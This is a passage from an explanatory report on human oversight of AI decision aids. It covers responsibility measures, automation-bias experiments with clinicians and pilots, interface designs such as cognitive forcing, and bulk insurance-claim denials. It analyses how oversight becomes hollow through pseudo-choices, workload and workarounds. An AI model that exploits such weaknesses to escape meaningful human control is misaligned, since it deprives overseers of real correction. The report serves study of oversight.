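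The two conditions don't require a person to approve each decision. If an executive understands the fraud system, sets its limits and accepts responsibility for its errors, the bank might have meaningful control over automatic freezes. A person who approves every decision may still provide no meaningful control. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, repeat a well-known example of an operator in an isolated room who authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything about the targets.

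The account is too imprecise for an engineer building the approval screen, because it doesn't settle how much understanding is enough or whose reasons count when the bank and its customers disagree.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the human share of a decision. If we can predict everything the employee will do from the AI's output, the employee's share is zero. The share grows as the employee's actions become harder to predict from that output.

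They measure uncertainty with *entropy*. If an action *z* has probability *p*(*z*), the entropy of the set of possible actions *Z* is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) × log₂ *p*(*z*).

Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

*Z* is the action somebody carries out, such as freezing the account, not its consequences, such as the loss of a flat. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the facts the automation collected, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once we know all of these. A result of 0 means the automation's part fully determines the action, while 1 means the action is independent of it.

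In a simplified case, the system recommends a freeze for half of the accounts and no freeze for the other half, and the employee follows both recommendations equally often. The employee then freezes half of the accounts, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. If the employee follows 95% of recommendations, the uncertainty that remains is

−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29.

| Share of recommendations followed | Human share |
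| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The score rises quickly because a rare override is very hard to predict. An employee who overrides one recommendation in 20 already scores more than a quarter of the maximum.

Douer and Meyer use the measure mainly to predict how much a perfectly rational person would contribute, given how well the person and the machine can each tell a true case from a false one. In their example of a weapon that must distinguish targets from harmless objects, the human share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator. If both are quite accurate and equally good, the share is around half. The share can be the same whether the operator has to authorise each shot or only has a veto, because a rational operator would choose the same shots under both rules. Real operators may pay less attention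 when doing nothing counts as approval.

The human share of responsibility rises when the operator and the machine differ in risk tolerance. When the machine is three times as good as the operator and both give mistakes the same weight, the share is below 10%. It rises to 40–50% if the machine recommends firing on much stronger or much weaker evidence than the operator would require. The operator then has a reason to depart from the recommendation even when the machine has estimated the danger correctly.

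### Why unpredictability is not the same as responsibility

An employee who ignores the screen and tosses a coin follows half of the recommendations and gets the maximum score of 1. An employee who carefully investigates every account and agrees each time because the system happens to be right gets 0, the same score as one who approves everything without looking or one who always does the opposite of what the system recommends.

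The theoretical version of the measure avoids the coin-toss problem, since a rational person would not decide that way. The problem returns when a bank calculates the score from its records. If the bank rewarded high scores, employees could earn the reward by overriding the system arbitrarily, which would harm honest customers. The bank also can't tell from its records what the careful employee would have done if the system had been wrong, and that is the difference between the careful employee and the careless one.

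Douer and Meyer do not claim that causal responsibility is all there is to moral responsibility, and their measure is an average over many decisions. Their 2023 paper partly addresses these limits by adding two measures for a single past event.

One of these compares three estimates of the probabilities: one based only on the person's own evidence, one based only on the system's output, and one that combines both correctly. The person's share is high if the combined estimate is closer to the one from their own evidence. If their evidence and the system's output lead to the same probabilities, the share is 0.5. An employee who investigates and independently reaches the system's conclusion therefore gets half the credit, while an employee who looks only at the recommendation gets none.

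The other measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew at the time. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system has to detect a signal that is present 20% of the time. The system reports a signal, and its report alone would put the probability of a signal at 72%. The person's own observation alone would put it at 1%, and correctly combining the two gives 8%. The person rejects the alarm, but the signal is real. Their share of the information behind the decision is 79%, yet the rejection scores 100% for reasonableness because it had the higher expected value. So the person largely determined a decision that turned out badly, but they made no mistake. An investigator who only compared the alarm with the outcome would probably judge them more harshly.

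These measures require someone to reconstruct what the person saw and how strong that evidence was. This is feasible for a blurred shape on a screen but much harder for a judge's impression of a defendant. A decision-maker under investigation also has a reason to exaggerate how strong their evidence was.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer's 2019 study tested whether people behave as the theory predicts, using 60 students at Tel Aviv University in a simulated factory. The students saw rectangles of different heights and decided whether each was an intact or defective item. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. An automatic aid also classified each item, showing its result with a red or green light. Students gained one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

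Each student worked with a weak aid, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. The researchers varied how much the heights overlapped so that half of the students were about as accurate as the weak aid and the other half about as accurate as the strong one. They then calculated each student's share from the student's actual choices and asked the students to rate how much they had contributed, from 1 to 7.

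| Student and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak student, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly accurate except for weak students with a strong aid, whose share of causal responsibility was nearly four times as large as it should have been. These students overestimated their own ability and relied on the aid too little. They were worse at telling the items apart than the aid alone, and would have done better by always following it. Their extra responsibility came largely from making more mistakes. An institution that tries to increase the human share of decisions should check that it isn't just adding mistakes.

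In a second experiment, 30 weak students used two strong aids. One was set to weigh mistakes as the students did. The other almost never missed a defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones, as if its designers had a much lower tolerance for defects. With the second aid, the measured share rose from 43% to 85% and felt responsibility from 2.3 to 4.2. About half of its red lights were false alarms, so students had to use their own judgment. A tool whose risk threshold differs greatly from its user's can therefore leave more of the decision to the user, though partly because it is less useful.

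Douer and Meyer's results show that the students' felt responsibility rose and fell with their measured responsibility. This is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that people judge their own contribution quite accurately. Because they rescaled both scores before comparing them, they can't show that a student with a 46% share felt 46% responsible. Feelings of responsibility also depended most on how good the students thought the aid was, and less on how much they had actually contributed. A person who wrongly believes that a tool is excellent may therefore feel less responsible than they are.

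The students, mostly engineering undergraduates, judged rectangles and learned after each one whether they had been right. A judge who detains someone rarely gets such feedback, so they have less chance to learn how much their own judgment adds.

### A control room in a cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the measure to a real workplace, an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a container as empty when it still holds milk, and flushing it ruins the milk. To check, the operator can leave the control room, climb up to the container and look inside, which takes 15 minutes.

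A ruined container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and an unnecessary check costs 750. By the threshold formula for choosing between a safe and a risky action, the operator should check only if the chance of a false alert is above 750 / (750 + 5,040), or about 13%, but the actual chance is about 0.025%. Operators estimated that they could correctly remember 90% of the time whether a container was empty. Even when an operator thinks the container still has milk, the chance of a false alert rises only to about 0.2%. Obeying the alert is always the better policy, so the operator's calculated responsibility is zero.

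The researchers presented five employees with a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer thought he had acted wrongly and was fully responsible, and a production worker mostly agreed with them. The supervisor explained that the operator could have called his shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier.

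That sounds reasonable in hindsight, but the operator didn't know this alert was different from the others. With about 144 alerts a day and one false alert a month, the expected loss from obeying an alert is only about 1.3 shekels. Phoning someone about every alert would make sense only if each call cost less than that.

In another case, the operator suspected a false alert, went to check and found that the container was empty after all. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker held him responsible for the delay. An operator at this factory can therefore expect some blame for mistakenly trusting or doubting the system.

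Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, which is appropriate for five people. They say the answers resemble the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain what people do by their character instead of their circumstances. The managers may also have been answering a different question, about what lawyers and philosophers call role responsibility. The operator has this responsibility for ruined milk because preventing it is part of his job, however little he could do.

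A score of zero also doesn't mean that the operator caused nothing. He pressed the button, and the milk would have survived if he hadn't. The score measures whether he added anything to the alert, which is only one part of causation. The stronger defence is that he had good reason to believe the alert, which depends on what he knew. If he had seen a colleague fill the container ten minutes earlier, the average score would still be zero, but pressing the button would have been careless.

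### How many options a person needs to feel responsible

Faas and colleagues tested how restricting a person's options affects their sense of responsibility. They recruited 274 participants online and showed them ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble, for example because of strong wind, a broken camera or nearby trees. Each time, the screen then showed six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

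A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

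| Selectable actions | Felt responsibility for the last crash | Accuracy in the first nine videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six, four or two | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |
| One | Lower than in every other group | Higher than in every other group |

Participants with one selectable action also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt that they knew less about it. Although they felt less responsible, they did not blame the developer more. It is unclear whether the groups judged the AI's responsibility differently. The abstract reports no difference, but the results include a significant one between the groups with one and six actions.

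The accuracy of the one-action group is little evidence about human oversight, because the only action they could select was always correct. They could fail only by rejecting it or running out of time. A real system will sometimes remove the right action, just as a prediction set sometimes omits the right answer. If this happened in one case out of 20, people with one action could save at most 95% of the drones, whatever they did.

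More surprisingly, cutting six actions to two did not clearly help. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) offer a possible reason in *Give Me a Choice*, an earlier report on the same experiment. The wrong actions they left selectable were those people had chosen most often in a previous study, so the AI mostly removed actions that few people would have picked anyway. There are also signs of some benefit. In one of the report's statistical models, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate in the first video than people with two.

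The same report found that having only one action to select made the work feel less meaningful, and that the difference grew over the ten videos. Among people who had at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. This doesn't show that autonomy improves decisions, since recognising the right action may itself make people feel more in control.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as people keep a meaningful choice. The experiment supports this only for people with no particular experience of drones, supervising a simulation in which a crash had no real consequences. A professional who expects an investigation might feel responsible even with a single option, or might be quicker to blame the software.

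The groups differed in more than the number of actions when they answered the question. People with one action had seen the AI's choice succeed repeatedly before it failed. The others had already crashed some drones through their own mistakes, and may have felt more responsible for the last crash because they were used to thinking of crashes as their fault.

No participant could have prevented that crash, so by the control condition none of them was responsible for it, however many actions they could select. The participants with one action felt less responsible, which was more accurate. Those with two, four or six actions felt responsible for a crash they could not have avoided, probably because they did not know that the other actions would have failed too.

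A designer could exploit this by adding a second option to a screen that has only one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act. Their experiment did not test whether an obviously bad second option would make people feel responsible, because the wrong action in the two-action group was tempting. If it would, the bank could add a useless button to its approval screen, and its employees would feel more responsible for freezes they still could not prevent.

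## Whether interface design keeps the judgement with the person

One test of an interface is whether its users reject the AI's wrong advice and still accept its correct advice. If they don't, their approval adds little to the decision, however responsible they feel.

### Appropriate reliance

People show *appropriate reliance* on an AI system when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Zhang explains in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), a dissertation that includes studies of professional pilots, that people can fail by accepting wrong advice (*overreliance*) or rejecting correct advice (*underreliance*).

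Overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose three nurses each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| Nurse | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Distrusts the AI | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80 |
| Checks selectively | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 88 |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would rate a nurse who approves everything the AI proposes as highly as a nurse who distrusts it, although the first contributes nothing.

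The best balance also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, the nurse who approves everything has a total loss of 80, the selective nurse 36 and the distrustful nurse 32. The distrustful nurse is therefore slightly the best for this hospital, even though another nurse makes more correct decisions.

In most experiments, researchers judge reliance by whether the advice was right, because this is easy to measure. Zhang notes that this can be unfair, since it may be sensible to follow a very reliable system even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. By the researchers' standard, the dairy operator who obeyed a false alert overrelied on the sensor, although obeying was the best policy.

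Appropriate reliance matters most when the person and the AI are supposed to do better together than either would alone. For other cases, Gaube and colleagues describe two less demanding goals for overseers: taking over when a system fails and catching its errors.

### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

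| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice, because the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with working unaided. But a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong AI advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

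Training does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, whose diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the trial as a test of whether trained doctors remain vulnerable when using AI is voluntary. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

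*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will treat their duty under the EU's rules to make overseers aware of automation bias as a duty to notify them that it exists. The trial is discouraging for that approach, because the physicians in it had received far more than a notice.

### Judging first and forced delays

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors and pilots already use checklists and pauses for this purpose. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

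Their participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- They decided alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
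- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer should help because they can then compare it with their own, and a disagreement may make them curious. Delaying the AI's answer gives people time to form their own but doesn't require them to do so. Showing the AI's advice only when people press a button is the mildest design, and they may pay more attention to advice they have asked for.

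The table shows how often the 199 participants in the analysis found the right ingredient to remove. The last row is not in the paper. It is a rough estimate from the other two rows, given that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
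| Meals the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as with an immediate suggestion, but forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong. The last row suggests that forcing also led people to reject a little more of the right advice. On the meals that the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI, so forcing reduced overreliance but did not come close to eliminating it. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a delay.

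Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did particularly badly with people who have a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking. The people who sign off on an institution's decisions may include some like this.

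Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing on plans, a newer kind of output. Language models often show a plan for a task as well as the finished work, and a user who checks the plan may find a mistake more easily. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

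People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered "what if" questions. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, neither exercise, nor the two combined, differed significantly from no exercise. The result therefore supports choosing the assumptions exercise over the "what if" questions more than it supports adding an exercise. The "what if" questions may have distracted people from the error.

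Judging first may also do harm if the person's first answer is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. A doctor who has written down "pneumonia" may defend it against good advice as well as bad. Whether judging first is worthwhile therefore depends on how accurate the doctor is without AI, and on how much worse it is to accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI than to reject a right one.

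### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, for instance by highlighting the words in a document that influenced it most. Users may treat the explanation as a sign that the system is competent without examining the reasons, though in theory a user who notices a bad reason will reject the advice.

In five experiments with 731 people, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. An explanation that points to a contract clause meets this condition because a lawyer can read the clause in seconds. A list of the factors behind a fraud score usually doesn't, because a bank employee still has to investigate the account to find out whether those factors matter.

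Explanations may also help least on hard tasks, where people most want help. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 200 people guessed professions from short biographies with the help of an AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the biographies were easy, but less so as they got harder, and tended to increase it for the hardest. Someone with no idea of the answer has little to compare the explanation with. A smaller image-recognition study, with 34 people, found no significant effect of explanations.

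Spitzer and colleagues tested AI explanations with 101 US radiologists, who diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4, now an old model: a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output | How often the AI was right | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
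| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the top item | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the AI's explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors. This seems right when reasoning is compared with the list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Reasoning therefore did better than a single diagnosis mainly because the AI's diagnoses were right more often when they came with reasoning, and radiologists were a little more willing to accept those right diagnoses.

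The comparison of wrong diagnoses is also unreliable because the AI made different mistakes in each format. Its error rates correspond to only five wrong cases with a single diagnosis, seven with the list and four with reasoning, and the wrong diagnoses in one format may have been harder to spot than those in another. The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, the reasoning had no significant advantage, and radiologists with the list did slightly better (96%) than those with reasoning (94%). Such high accuracy suggests that the AI was right in nearly all of these cases, so they provide little evidence of how people handle its mistakes.

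### Displayed uncertainty

A system can also display a confidence level, such as "60% confident". Users can then save their effort for the doubtful cases, which should help them catch errors without rejecting much good advice. Zhang cites several studies in which displaying confidence improved reliance.

Displaying an AI's confidence works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, and Zhang warns that AI systems can be wrong with high confidence. If a system reports 95% confidence in half of its errors, the display will steer users away from checking those errors. Buçinca and colleagues gave some participants a confidence figure when the simulated AI was uncertain, and these participants did no better than those who saw only an explanation. A hospital can test a system's confidence against past cases before displaying it. The system should have been right in about 80% of the cases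 where it was 80% confident.

### Withheld advice and help that adapts to the user

A designer can also withhold advice. In theory, this is justified when people feel bound by recommendations, but designers still have to decide when to do it. Leaving the choice to users does not always protect them from bad advice. ChatGPT was optional in the trial with 44 physicians, and its errors still lowered their scores. A compromise is to show part of a solution. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

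More recently, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos built a system that chooses how much help to give. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, says the system considers the user's skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence, then shows a full recommendation, part of an explanation or no answer. It learns which choice works best through reinforcement learning, by trying different actions and getting feedback on the results. Its designers can set it to aim for accurate decisions now or for users to learn more over time.

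In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients with help from an AI. Those whose help was adapted to improve accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than people working alone or the AI alone.

This is the most promising result among the designs so far, and the experiments were large. However, Harvard SEAS reports only the gain in overall accuracy, not how often people rejected wrong advice. Adaptive software also creates new ways to fail, as Zhang points out about earlier systems of this kind, because it can assess the user wrongly. If it overestimates a tired doctor and withholds an answer that would have prevented a mistake, the doctor will have made the decision alone without choosing to. A hospital using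 such a system would need to record what help it gave in each case, or nobody could fairly assess what the doctor should have known.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Recommendations add to the user's work. A doctor who sees "heart failure" has to work out what is wrong and also work backwards from that answer to decide whether it fits the patient. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed *evaluative AI*, which helps people compare possible answers and leaves the choice to them. For each diagnosis the doctor considers, the software would list the evidence for and against it. It would not recommend one, so the doctor would have no recommendation to approve without thinking. The list might show that a fever supports pneumonia, while swollen ankles count against it and support heart failure.

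When Zhang finished the dissertation in September 2024, evaluative AI was still only a proposal, with no working system or experiment behind it. Zhang's own work with pilots tested a related idea. Pilots sometimes have to land at an unplanned airport because of a sick passenger or bad weather. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots handled three such emergencies with one of four displays:

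- data about nearby airports, without any AI
- recommended airports once an emergency began
- continuous hints about problems at each airport, such as a storm on the route, without a recommendation
- continuous hints, followed by recommendations in an emergency

In one emergency, the AI rated Hanover the best choice but had no information about the heavy traffic there. Pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots without AI. Those who had continuous hints made this mistake less often than those with recommendations alone, but still more often than those without AI. The hints kept pilots thinking about their options throughout the flight, so fewer of them had to start from the AI's answer.

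Pilots who saw only recommendations took about as long as those with hints, because they stopped to review the AI's choice. In another emergency, pilots who saw both hints and recommendations were faster, since the recommendation confirmed a plan they had already made. This suggests showing a recommendation late, after the user has done most of the thinking, but the evidence is weak because only about eight pilots used each display.

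Spitzer's study suggests that listing alternatives isn't enough to keep the judgement with the doctor. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it more often if it headed a list of five than if it was the only answer. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that five options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. But the list differed from evaluative AI in two ways that may matter. It ranked the diagnoses, in effect recommending the top one, and it gave reasons for each diagnosis but not against it.

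### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested whether people use these displays more carefully when more depends on the decision. The 52 participants, recruited online, diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures made of eight blocks, first alone and then with an AI that diagnosed 28 of the 40 creatures correctly. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and expected £4.50, which would shrink below 90%. Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end.

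With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it accepted wrong advice more often. This is more surprising because the bonus rules gave the raised-stakes group more reason to look for the AI's mistakes. Always following the AI would have given 70% accuracy, enough for part of the low-stakes bonus but too low for any of the raised-stakes one.

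Johnson also looked at cases where a participant had diagnosed a creature correctly alone and the AI then got it wrong. In the low-stakes group, the odds that participants kept their right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. That relationship disappeared in the raised-stakes group, where multiplying Johnson's two estimates, 3.09 for time and 0.32 for the change under raised stakes, gives an odds ratio of about 1. Johnson writes that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but these figures support only the weaker claim that extra time stopped helping.

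The experiment was small, and it is unclear how raising the stakes affected people's thinking, since both groups rated the task's importance at a median of five out of five. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgment or felt that the AI shared the responsibility. An institution shouldn't treat two minutes spent on a screen as proof of two minutes of judgment, because the person may have spent them looking for a reason to agree.

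### Slower work, annoyance and workarounds

Forcing takes extra time. A 30-second delay adds 50 minutes to a day with 100 decisions. Users also tend to dislike it. Buçinca's participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than an immediate suggestion, and they tended to trust and prefer the designs with which they did worst when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that users considered the "what if" questions more helpful than the exercise about assumptions, although the exercise worked better. A company that chooses its interface by surveying its staff may therefore choose a bad one.

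Annoyed users can get around a forcing design. If the software hides the AI's answer until an employee enters their own, an employee in a hurry can type anything and then copy the AI's. The record would show two separate judgments, although there was only one.

The benefits may also fade. Most of these experiments took an hour or less. Zhang and colleagues had 47 people make 50 decisions with AI recommendations, either in one sitting or in ten short sessions. Overreliance rose over time in both groups, so fatigue from a long session can't fully explain it. People may check less as they get used to a system.

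Designers can also make people too sceptical. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns that people might learn to discount sound advice, which would make the AI less useful.

### Three months with eight tutors

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant as part of their ordinary jobs. Each week, every tutor reviewed at least five of the assistant's conversations with students and wrote comments on how it should have behaved. The researchers held two workshops, handed out questionnaires and sat in on weekly meetings for three months. After two months, they added features to the tutors' screens and changed the assistant once in response to the tutors' comments.

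Tutors liked an added filter that made the work less repetitive by letting them choose which conversations to review, and an added page where they could share interesting cases with each other. But the researchers found three problems that the interface changes did not fix.

Tutors did not know whether their comments had any effect, partly because the assistant changed only once, as the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them. A better screen could have shown a comment's effect only if the comment had one.

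The tutors also had no agreed standard for what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and saw the opposite as a problem in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody with authority has to decide how much help the assistant should give a student. Likewise, a doctor can't reliably reject advice for being too risky if the hospital has never decided how much risk is acceptable.

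The tutors felt cut off from the students. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The new screen let tutors message students, but the students were anonymous and couldn't reply.

Tutors worked around these problems. They had been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels before the researchers added a page for it. One used the student messaging feature to comment on specific mistakes by the AI. These workarounds were harmless and even useful, but they show that a record of which buttons people press can be misleading.

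The study measured how the tutors experienced their work, not how many errors they caught, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. So it is better evidence of what can go wrong in a real oversight job than of how often problems occur.

### What happens when the user fears blame

None of these studies appears to have put anyone's career at risk or exposed them to a lawsuit. Buçinca and colleagues offered $3 to the best performer in each batch of participants, and the higher stakes in Johnson's study were a few pounds. The radiologists' and physicians' answers could not harm a patient, and the pilots flew a simulator. The tutors were doing their real jobs, but nothing in the study suggests they would have faced a penalty for missing an error.

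The interface designs mostly try to improve what people believe, but a defensive decision-maker may already believe the right thing. For example, a judge who fears hostile press coverage detains a defendant with a 15% risk although the court would want a release. Making an estimate before seeing the AI's, reading a good explanation and seeing an accurate confidence figure might all confirm the 15% without changing the judge's decision.

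The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. So a design that works for anonymous volunteers may work better or worse for people who expect an investigation. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result might protect a radiologist who disagrees with the AI, since mock jurors were more forgiving when the radiologist had done so. But it also records the radiologist's first answer. A radiologist who first suspects a bleed and then accepts the AI's "clear" result would be in a very weak position in court if the suspicion turned out to be right.

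The safe course for that radiologist is to order a test for every scan that either the radiologist or the AI flags as a possible bleed. If each flags 10 of 100 scans, with four in common, the hospital does 16 tests instead of 10.

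## How workflow, workload and review affect the final decision

A reviewer who decides 300 cases in a six-hour shift has 72 seconds per case to open the file, read the AI's recommendation, check it and record a decision. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check 72 cases and has no time for the other 228. A better screen would not solve this problem, and a forced delay of 30 seconds would use over 40% of the time available for each case.

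Workload also favours agreement, because disagreeing usually takes longer. Suppose a reviewer has six hours to decide on 300 recommendations. Approving one takes 40 seconds, while overriding one takes six minutes because the reviewer has to find evidence and write a justification. The reviewer therefore has time for at most 30 overrides. If the AI is wrong in 45 cases, at least 15 of its mistakes will go through, even if the reviewer can recognise every one. Whoever set the number of cases has limited how often the reviewer can disagree, even if nobody told the reviewer to agree with the AI.

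### Denying insurance claims in bulk

The American health insurer Cigna handles some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports, based on internal documents and interviews with former executives, that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. According to the report, the doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Courthouse News cites the report's figure of as many as 60,000 denials a month by a single doctor.

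Denying 60,000 claims takes 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending 72 seconds on each would take 1,200 hours, more than there are in a month. If the figures are right, the doctor cannot have reviewed the claims one by one. The *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by Cigna's customers alleges that doctors used PxDx to deny claims in batches of hundreds or thousands, evading a legal duty to review each one.

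Cigna accepts that it uses PxDx but disputes most of the other allegations. Its lawyers called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how the process works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. The judge dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their cases. He let other claims go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

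The figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong. If an insurance plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, simple matching software can get the answer right without a doctor. In that case the doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision, so the doctor's share on Douer and Meyer's measure is zero.

### Penalties for careful work

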